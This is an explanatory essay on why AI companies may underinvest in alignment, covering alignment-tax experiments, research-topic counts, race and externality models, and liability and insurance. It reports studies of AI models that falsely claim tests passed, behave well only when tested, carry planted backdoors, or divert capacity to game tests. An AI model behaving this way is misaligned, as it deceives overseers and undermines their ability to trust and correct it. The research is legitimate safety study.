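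A discount rate of 20 percent may also be too high for protection. Investors demand high returns from ventures whose returns rise and fall with the economy. Protection is more like insurance, which pays off when things go wrong, and standard finance theory applies a lower rate to such payoffs. But the company doesn't know whether the failure would happen. If the chance is one in four, the expected saving is only $25 million, worth $17 million today even at 5 percent. The company may also leave out losses that would fall on other people.

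A more serious objection is that investors in AI have been willing to wait a long time. In 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which did not yet have a commercial product. That sum was about 36 times OpenAI's revenue in 2022. People who bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion were mostly paying for profits they expected years in the future.

Those shareholders should care about a disaster in eight years, since it could destroy most of the profits they are paying for. If it would wipe out nearly all of the company's $1.5 trillion value, making it one percentage point less likely is worth up to 1 percent of that, or $15 billion. The share price already reflects the wait, so no further discounting is needed. At the rough estimate of $430 million a quarter, $15 billion would pay for more than eight years of Anthropic's compute for safety research. Impatience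 alone therefore does not explain the size of the gap well.

But investors in capabilities can profit before the final payoff. OpenAI's early backers saw the company gain its first customers with GPT-3 and millions more with ChatGPT. Each success let the company raise money at a higher valuation and gave earlier investors a chance to sell their shares at a gain. Protection against a future disaster offers few such milestones. The disaster wouldn't have happened in the early years anyway, so its absence then is little evidence that the protection works.

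Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the closest counterexample. It raised $1 billion within months, though it had no product and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more intelligent than people. Its backers were willing to fund a distant goal that included safety. But they hope to profit from the superintelligence itself, which a team that worked only on making other companies' systems safe could not offer them.

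## When does alignment work pay for itself?

Alignment work pays for itself when it fixes a fault that customers notice. Customers want an AI system that does what they ask, so training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell. This is a serious objection to the idea that profit pulls companies away from alignment, and experiments going back to 2022 support it. But those experiments mostly measure how helpful a model is and how often it gives harmful answers. Customers can't tell from ordinary use whether a model behaves well only when somebody is testing it, so fixing that fault brings in little money.

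### Positive and negative alignment taxes

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. If alignment work costs C dollars and changes the value of the product from V₀ to V₁, the tax is

C − (V₁ − V₀)

Suppose a company spends $10 million teaching a model to follow instructions, and the product earns $30 million more as a result. The alignment tax is −$20 million, so the company would do this work even if it didn't care about alignment.

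*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that researchers should look for techniques like this because competition would push every developer to adopt them, including those with no interest in safety. Its main example is RLHF, which all the leading companies use because it makes their models more useful. Alignment researchers seem open to such work. In a survey the essay describes, about 70 percent of more than 100 grant-funded researchers disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

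Commenters on the essay objected that "alignment tax" can mean several things. One meaning includes what the money could have earned elsewhere. If $10 million spent on alignment brings in $30 million, and the same amount spent on capabilities would have brought in $50 million, the company gave up $20 million by choosing alignment, even though the alignment work made a profit.

Another commenter distinguished a technique from how a developer uses it. RLHF judges usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model might be more useful, because it would refuse nothing. On this view, harmlessness has an alignment tax that the gains from helpfulness hide. The essay's authors replied that some techniques can serve either purpose, while others, including RLHF, inherently improve both. The commenter has the stronger argument, since a developer can choose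 what the judges reward.

A third commenter pointed out that even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average, safe transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally, could still be harder to build than the dangerous kind. Instruction-following makes today's chatbots better, but the easiest way to build a far more powerful system might still produce an unsafe one. The authors accepted this point. It limits what the experiments below can show, because they all measure the effect of alignment training on existing models.

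### InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistants

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known example of a negative tax. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a base model. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and to rank the model's answers to about 33,000. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The team used these small datasets to train models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

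The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

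Training the largest model with RLHF took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more alignment training was a more cost-effective way to help their customers than a larger model. Alignment effort clearly achieved more here than the same amount of capabilities effort, but the measure of progress was customer satisfaction. GPT-3 was also easy to improve because nobody had yet trained it to follow instructions.

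The training also imposed an alignment tax by lowering scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the pretraining text back in recovered most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues took the tax seriously because developers might reject a technique that lowers performance too much and use more capable, unaligned models instead.

A model that people prefer can still behave worse in other respects. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. InstructGPT was also better at following instructions, including bad ones, so when asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

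Anthropic also tried to train models to be harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one set of comparisons in which people looked for helpful answers and another in which they tried to provoke harmful ones. They then trained models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and gave them seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense.

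Training on the feedback made small models worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved, on average, when they had to answer without examples, and did as well as before when the prompt included a few. The larger models also got better at programming, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. These gains were modest, and adding a couple of examples to the prompt of a coding model that hadn't been trained on the feedback worked slightly better. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have given the large models an advantage.

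Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did worse than chance at predicting the other. But the conflict was milder in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

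More recent studies disagree about the size of the tax, mainly because they use different training data and measure different losses. Crude safety training can greatly reduce a model's capabilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on 1,000 examples of harmful requests. The answers included long reasoning in one version of the data, SafeChain, and refused after a short, fixed thought in the other, DirectRefusal.

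| s1.1-32B | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Either kind of training took less than 15 minutes on eight chips, so lost performance was nearly the only downside. The safety gains did not always justify that loss. After SafeChain training, a second model, LIMO, scored about 8 points lower on a science test, and its share of harmful answers rose by a point. A third model lost only 1 point on the science test, but its safety improved less than s1.1-32B's.

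*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Huang and colleagues' results do not justify "inevitably", because they trained only on safety examples, whereas OpenAI had mixed in other material when training InstructGPT. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on how developers train and test their models, and advises against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

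The results in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fit the later survey better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data, making up about 1 percent of the total. The model then chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of test scenarios instead of 45 percent, and its average score on seven capabilities tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) goes further. It calls the alignment tax "a design choice" and reports that better training data eliminated it between two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. But part of its evidence measures how a model's internal components interact, which has no clear connection to what customers would pay for.

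Ordinary capabilities tests can miss some of the helpfulness a model loses through safety training, because a math problem rarely sets that training off. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) instead used harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. It compared four models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been disabled, and used another model to judge which answers were more helpful. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English.

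On two of the three sets of requests, refusals explained little of this extra loss. Both versions of the model answered, but the safety-trained one tended to give less complete or less practical information. A customer notices a refusal and may complain about it, but has no easy way to notice a missing detail. A small loss of helpfulness can also mean that safety training is barely working, as was the case for one model in some languages.

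The usual definition of the tax can also hide gains. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a training method meant to avoid the tax, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. The tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves, so a study that uses this definition can never find a negative tax.

These studies show that careful training can keep the alignment tax low for faults that researchers know how to test for, so the tax alone is a weak reason for a company to leave those faults unfixed. The studies don't give a single figure for the tax.

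### Faults that customers can and cannot see

A low tax gives a company little reason to fix a fault that nobody notices. Alignment failures differ a great deal in this respect:

| Failure | Can a customer notice it? | Would fixing it bring in money now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model ignores an instruction | Yes, at once | Yes |
| It says a task succeeded when it didn't | Yes, if the customer checks | Yes, but so might making the false claim more convincing |
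| It tells users what they want to hear | Sometimes, but they may like it | Unclear |
| It fails badly in rare, high-stakes cases | Most customers never see it happen | A little, through lawsuits and reputation |
| It behaves well only when tested | No | Hardly at all, until something goes wrong |

When a coding model falsely claims that all the tests have passed, a programmer can run the tests, discover the fault and complain. The model's developer can stop these complaints by making the model's reports true. But if it trains the model on the judgments of people who don't run the tests, it rewards convincing reports whether or not they are true. Customers would then complain less too, even though the fault might only have become harder to see.

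Rare failures are hard to see because each customer has so little experience of them. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A customer who gives it 10,000 tasks has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

of ever seeing this happen. More than nine in ten such customers could not tell the model from a perfectly safe one. The developer is in a better position, since a billion tasks would produce about 10,000 disasters, and it may have to pay for some of them. But even the developer's records contain nothing about failures that would happen only in situations that haven't come up yet, such as a model gaining control of much more important systems.

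Protection is hardest to sell against faults that testing doesn't reveal. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen models of five sizes. A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the fault. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five sizes, so most of the difficulty was in knowing what to repair. A planted backdoor may differ from a fault that arises by itself, but a developer would have at least as much trouble finding a fault that nobody had planted.

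Canale also distinguishes observed alignment, which is what a developer's tests report, from true alignment. If a developer has corrected C failures and U others remain undetected, its tests report a perfect score, while the true share of failures corrected is

C / (C + U)

In Canale's made-up example, a developer has corrected 15 failures and missed 2, so true alignment is 88 percent. Customers and investors can reward the company only for the score they see, which is already 100 percent.

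Even safety training data can focus on the more familiar faults. Tice and colleagues used public safety data for post-training and found that it dealt mostly with toxic text and misuse, while their test scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. After this post-training, their best-behaved model became slightly more likely to choose the misaligned action, which they attribute to the mismatch between the data and the tests.

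### What companies choose to study

If companies prefer alignment work that improves their products, their publications should reflect that. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, all on research meant to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It assigns each paper to the one topic that fits best, and considers whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful.

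| Topic | Papers | Main incentives, according to Delaney and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving human feedback | 31 | More helpful products, often quickly |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help to satisfy regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since preventing it may make AI agents less useful |
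| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | Little benefit to current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and reputation |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | Little benefit, and a risk of bad publicity |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Some usefulness, but blame for failures is unclear |
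| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Allows a company to use models it doesn't trust |

The most popular topic also has the quickest commercial payoff. Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to remain neglected without outside support: safety by design, deliberately misaligned models and interactions between AI systems. Deliberately misaligned models let researchers check whether a safety technique would catch a hidden fault. But a company that demonstrates such a fault may alarm the public, encourage new regulation and make itself easier to sue.

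Honesty doesn't fit the pattern, since it would be very valuable to customers but had only three papers. This is possibly because companies keep commercially useful results to themselves, which would make the count understate commercially valuable work. The count also gives a short paper the same weight as a large team's year-long project, and it missed some work, including DeepMind research on interactions between AI systems.

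A larger and more recent count suggests that companies neglect some visible problems as well. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies contributed to 383 of them. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers, and 6 percent of university papers, dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation, or legal liabilities like false statements and coding errors.

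Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have reason not to investigate problems that could hurt sales or invite regulation, or not to publish what they find. That would explain why customers' complaints don't always lead to public research. But the 4 percent comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which can miss relevant papers. Universities also did only slightly better, even though they have no products to protect.

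Interpretability is the most disputed case. The essay that compares it to rocketry cites the American space program, which took 4.4 percent of the federal budget at its peak, and notes that landing a rocket on the Moon required much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. It suggests that interpretability is likewise popular because companies can use it to find inefficiencies in their models. One reply questions the history, noting that less than half of the Apollo budget paid for launch vehicles and that NASA tended to adapt military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's.

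Delaney and colleagues' paper count gives some support to the reply that researchers like interpretability for its well-defined projects and quick feedback. All three companies would benefit commercially from understanding their models better, yet Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this. Commercial incentives could still matter indirectly. Another commenter argues that young researchers choose interpretability partly because it prepares them for well-paid engineering jobs, which it would do even if no company used their results.

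The essay's claim that interpretability increasingly dominates the field looks wrong, at least for published papers. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while robustness, defenses, limits on capabilities and the study of threats together rose from 18 percent to 60 percent. Much of that growth followed the release of chatbots, which suggests that commercial products do steer the field, but mostly toward protecting those products.

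Agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization mathematically, fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent over the same period. The essay's theory of incentives would predict this decline, since the field has almost no commercial use. But slow progress would have had the same effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was long one of the field's main supporters, moved away from this research because it no longer expected significant results in time.

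## Why might companies spend less on alignment than society would want?

A company pays the full cost of its alignment work but gets only part of the benefit. Economists call the benefit to others a positive externality. Preventing an AI disaster has a very large one, because most of the people it protects own no shares in the company. Alignment work can also take years to produce a benefit, but that is a separate problem, and the externality would exist even if the benefit were immediate.

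Businesses that use AI have good reason to prevent errors that would lose them customers, but much less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes, especially while they are racing one another.

### Three causes of underinvestment

The simplest reason is that most of the harm from misaligned AI would fall on people outside the company. Suppose $50 million of alignment work would prevent $200 million of expected harm, of which $20 million would fall on the company and $180 million on other people. Society would gain four times what the work costs, but the company would lose $30 million by doing it.

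Courts can make a company pay for harm to others, but only until its money runs out. Legal scholars call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A $200 million precaution that halves the chance of disaster would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million but the company's by only $50 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

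An AI company could cause far more damage than it could pay for. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, according to the economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that rate, Anthropic's entire value of $1.5 trillion would cover 150,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, so an equally deadly AI-designed virus would do nearly nine times that much damage. Anthropic's share price would also collapse after such a disaster, leaving even less for the victims.

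The third cause is that published safety methods help rivals. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five companies $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, but a company that developed it alone would lose $10 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) names these spillovers and high upfront costs as reasons AI developers do too little safety research.

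Discoveries about capabilities can also leak to rivals, but a company that keeps them secret can sell a better product. Keeping a safety method secret helps the company less, because the other four companies' systems stay as dangerous as before, and any of them could cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

### Companies would suffer too

AI companies have plenty of reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would destroy them too. Even a small reduction in that risk would be worth billions of dollars to Anthropic's shareholders. But this argument works best for a company without rivals.

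*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. Gan notes in the paper on allocating compute that each firm in this model makes the choice only once. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

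The model also has a critical market size, a number of firms above which winning the race has a negative expected value and the firms race anyway. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company would gain $50 billion from building AGI safely and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If the chance of catastrophe is p, winning is worth, in billions of dollars,

(1 − p) × 50 − p × 100

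At a 20 percent risk, winning is worth $20 billion. At 40 percent it is worth −$10 billion, so the company would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, dropping out is worth −$40 billion, and the company does better by trying to win. In this example the value of winning turns negative when the risk passes one third, so the critical market size is the number of firms at which the risk reaches that level. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

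Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model. Below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms can invest in both speed and safety. Above that size, extra resources increase the danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies race despite an expected loss. It argues that the threat of a shared catastrophe, however large, will not necessarily make rivals hold back, contrary to an intuition from nuclear deterrence.

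Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives explicit equations for a related race. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all of them, and harm to the public does not enter the calculation at all. Let V be the reduction in cumulative risk from one more month of delay. Companies that set a common pace would accept the extra month when

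V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate. A company that competes with N − 1 others accepts it only when

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how much a one-month lead improves a company's odds of winning it. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the risk that its speed adds. The rest of the formula is the value of taking the prize from another company, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, a competing company would delay a month only if that removed at least about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the threshold for a coordinated industry.

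| Companies | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, competing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, competing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, competing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Any number, at the best common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

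The direction of these results is more useful than the numbers. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three companies would spend half their compute on capabilities research. The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race, so slowing down costs them less in the model than it would in reality. But the model is still an answer to the reply about self-interest, because competing companies in it take much more risk than is good for them even if a catastrophe would hurt nobody outside the industry.

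Companies that can watch and react to one another may do better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the firms are tied, they can both pause when their systems' capabilities are slightly ahead of safety knowledge, but they race when capabilities are far ahead. They may race permanently even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as their top speed. Pausing is easier to sustain if the firms also count some of the harm to the public.

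### Errors that cost a business money

A travel agency that uses an AI chatbot has a more ordinary problem. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's own reputation suffers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that use it. Access lowers each firm's production costs but adds the cost of accidents. Safety training reduces that cost with diminishing returns, so that

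cost per unit = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The provider trains on n safety examples and the firm adds k of its own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's examples suit the firm's work. The cost of a perfectly trained model is a, while b measures how expensive errors are and β how quickly more data reduces them. Each firm adds examples until the next one costs more than it saves, which gives a target of

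k_m = (β × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

where λ is the price of an example and A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. Competition makes A larger than the industry as a whole would want, because a firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain even though the industry has only moved them around.

If β is 1 and the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), then by the formulas each firm's target exceeds the level that maximizes industry profit by 15 percent with two firms and by 53 percent with five. But each firm's target is 17 percent lower with five firms than with two, because competition also leaves each firm with fewer sales to protect.

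Firms can invest more than is best for industry profit and still invest too little for society. In the same example, the five firms aim about 3 percent below the level that is best for the industry and its customers together. Even that level is calculated without counting the harm that accidents do directly to customers.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety training than the firms that use its model. The training helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through access fees, which it negotiates with each firm separately. The firms might all gain by paying for more training together, but they can't arrange this in any single negotiation, so the provider may invest too little.

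Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful. The results apply to toxic answers and bad advice, which businesses can learn about from their accidents, but provide little evidence about a failure that could happen only once.

### AI agents that divert resources

Tsoy treats safety as something that firms buy to prevent mistakes. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, instead models AI agents that have goals of their own. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines firms that each give an agent some computing capacity, A. The agent can use this capacity for productive work or divert an amount b to something its owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. It chooses b to maximize

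m(X) × profit(A − b) + f(b)

where f(b) is the agent's reward from the unwanted task. The total amount that all agents divert, X, affects everyone, because it raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output:

q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX)

The parameter ξ measures how sensitive this risk is to diversion, and m(X) is the share of profits that firms expect to keep after allowing for the disaster.

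Market prices partly limit how much capacity the agents divert. When the agents divert capacity, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, and because the agents also care about profit, they divert less than they would have at the old wage.

The shared risk weakens this restraint. A disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' test scores, so agents find productive work less attractive as a disaster becomes more likely. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity away from productive work, depending on what they expect other agents to do. The probability of disaster is about 14 percent at the lowest level and 99 percent at the highest.

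A company that installs more AI capacity ignores the effects on wages and on this shared risk. With one industry and moderate feedback from the risk, companies therefore install too much. In another example, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, companies can instead install too little, because more AI in one industry can raise the price of the other industry's products and draw that industry's agents back to productive work.

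Pinter finds that companies don't necessarily spend too little on verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. When every firm verifies more, they produce more and wages rise, which makes productive AI work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. If there were no shared risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would even make people better off.

A coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification does better. If companies start from the spending they would choose on their own, the improved control makes up for the lost capacity, so production stays about the same while diversion and the risk of disaster fall. This result bears most directly on the balance between capabilities and alignment because the two kinds of spending compete for the same budget.

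Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values and got twelve sets of answers. The models' central estimates imply that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of disaster in a year. The shared risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. These estimates are a poor substitute for measurements because they are AI systems' guesses about how AI systems behave.

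### Why the models disagree about competition

The main disagreement comes from what a company wins by being safer than its rivals.

| Model | Main benefit of safety to the company | Effect of more competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A lower risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm | More speed and more danger |
| Tsoy | Lower costs than its rivals | More safety than is best for industry profit, but sometimes less in total |
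| Pinter | More productive work from its own agents | No direct answer, since each firm is too small to affect its rivals |

In Tsoy's model, a careful firm has fewer accidents and takes customers from careless ones. In a race to AGI, a careful firm finishes later and still suffers if a careless one causes a catastrophe. Competition therefore rewards safety when customers or courts penalize each firm for its own failures, but it rewards speed when the first firm to finish gets the reward and everyone shares the danger. One company can face both incentives, so it might work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting people while neglecting the risk of losing control of a future system.

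Even models in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor differ on whether adding competitors increases the risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players choose how far to push an activity that kills them all beyond some unknown threshold. The danger arises only when there are at least two players, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A paper Polborn co-wrote a year later found that more firms increase the risk. In that model, firms draw speed and safety from the same limited resources, so a firm that speeds up has less left for safety.

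Competition can also make companies too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may delay releasing AI and let rivals take the risk of discovering its dangers. But firms may release it too early when the first to do so gains an advantage, particularly if their systems use similar technology.

### How much would society want to spend?

Jones estimates what Americans should be willing to spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, counting only the lives of people alive today. If they spend a share s of their income on it, the best share satisfies

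s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, which gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or about 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year.

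The full model gives much larger amounts. Optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP under Jones's baseline assumptions and averages above 8 percent across many simulations. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a different model, finds that society should pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year even if the chance of extinction is about 1 percent.

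One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion, about 170 times what Anthropic seems to spend each year on compute for safety research. The gap is still very large after allowing for spending by other companies and governments, and for the fact that Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the risk, not only alignment.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones assumes in the baseline case that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Nobody has measured either number. If the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero. Alignment research also couldn't absorb $290 billion quickly, which is nearly $500 million for each of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. The case for spending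 much more than today is therefore considerably stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

Opinion polls suggest the public wants more caution, though respondents don't have to give anything up for it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

A company's share price reflects little of the harm a catastrophe would do. At Jones's value of life, a 1 percent risk of death for 340 million Americans is a loss of $34 trillion. The same risk to Anthropic's value is a loss of $15 billion, less than a two-thousandth as much. Shareholders and executives would lose their own lives too, but they are a tiny part of the population.

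### What a researcher gains

Researchers face the same problem as companies, because they keep their pay but share the benefits of safer AI with everyone. Suppose a capabilities job pays $200,000 a year more than an alignment job, and a year of one person's alignment work reduces the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $3.4 million to Americans as a whole, but only one cent to the researcher who gives up $200,000 to achieve it.

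The $200,000 difference is invented, and the actual difference depends on where people work. A company may pay its alignment and capabilities staff similar salaries, in which case they have little financial reason to switch. Someone who could join a company but does alignment research at a university or nonprofit gives up more money, because those employers can't offer shares in a fast-growing business.

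Owning company stock also affects people who already work on alignment. Suppose a safety researcher holds $2 million of it and finds a problem. Reporting the problem would delay a new model and reduce the share price by 5 percent, which would cost the researcher $100,000, while most of the benefit would go to strangers. Many researchers would report it anyway, because they care about strangers and people choose their work for reasons other than money. But a field that depends on people accepting lower pay or personal losses will attract fewer people.

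Raising alignment salaries would help only if it increased the number of people who could do useful work. If the number of capable researchers is fixed in the short run, higher pay mostly moves them from one employer to another.

### Changing the incentives

**Liability** works well for harm that a company can pay for. In the example with $180 million of harm to outsiders, a company that had to compensate them would spend the $50 million and be $150 million better off. Liability works badly for catastrophes, since a bankrupt company can't pay and no court could collect damages after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that well-designed liability would still deter companies from releasing unsafe AGI. In practice, companies would have to pay before the catastrophe, perhaps through large penalties for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

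**Compulsory insurance** can make a company pay for risk in advance. Suppose the law requires the $10 billion company with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage in a year to buy $40 billion of insurance. The insurance and the company's own $10 billion would together cover half the damage. A fair premium is $400 million. The $200 million precaution that halves the risk now saves the company $200 million in premiums and $50 million of its own expected losses, so it is worth buying.

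This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the company has less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and that insurers have a mixed record. Some have paid for safety research and enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced their policies to win business or encouraged customers to meet safety requirements only on paper.

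Trout recommends requiring AI developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks but not routine ones, preferably through one specialized insurer that they own together. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. The insurance could cover large disasters but not human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

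**Minimum standards** don't depend on a company's ability to pay. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers total investment in safety, but if it is too strict, firms may stop using the AI model or its provider may leave the market. Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement, which would be very hard to achieve for faults that current tests can't detect.

Companies can also keep racing under standards for safety spending. Gan calculates that if three competing companies each had to use 25 percent of their compute for safety research instead of 5 percent, they would take that compute from serving customers and also raise capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if they also adopted the best common pace.

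Six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, though the audits could reduce the risk by improving companies' safety work.

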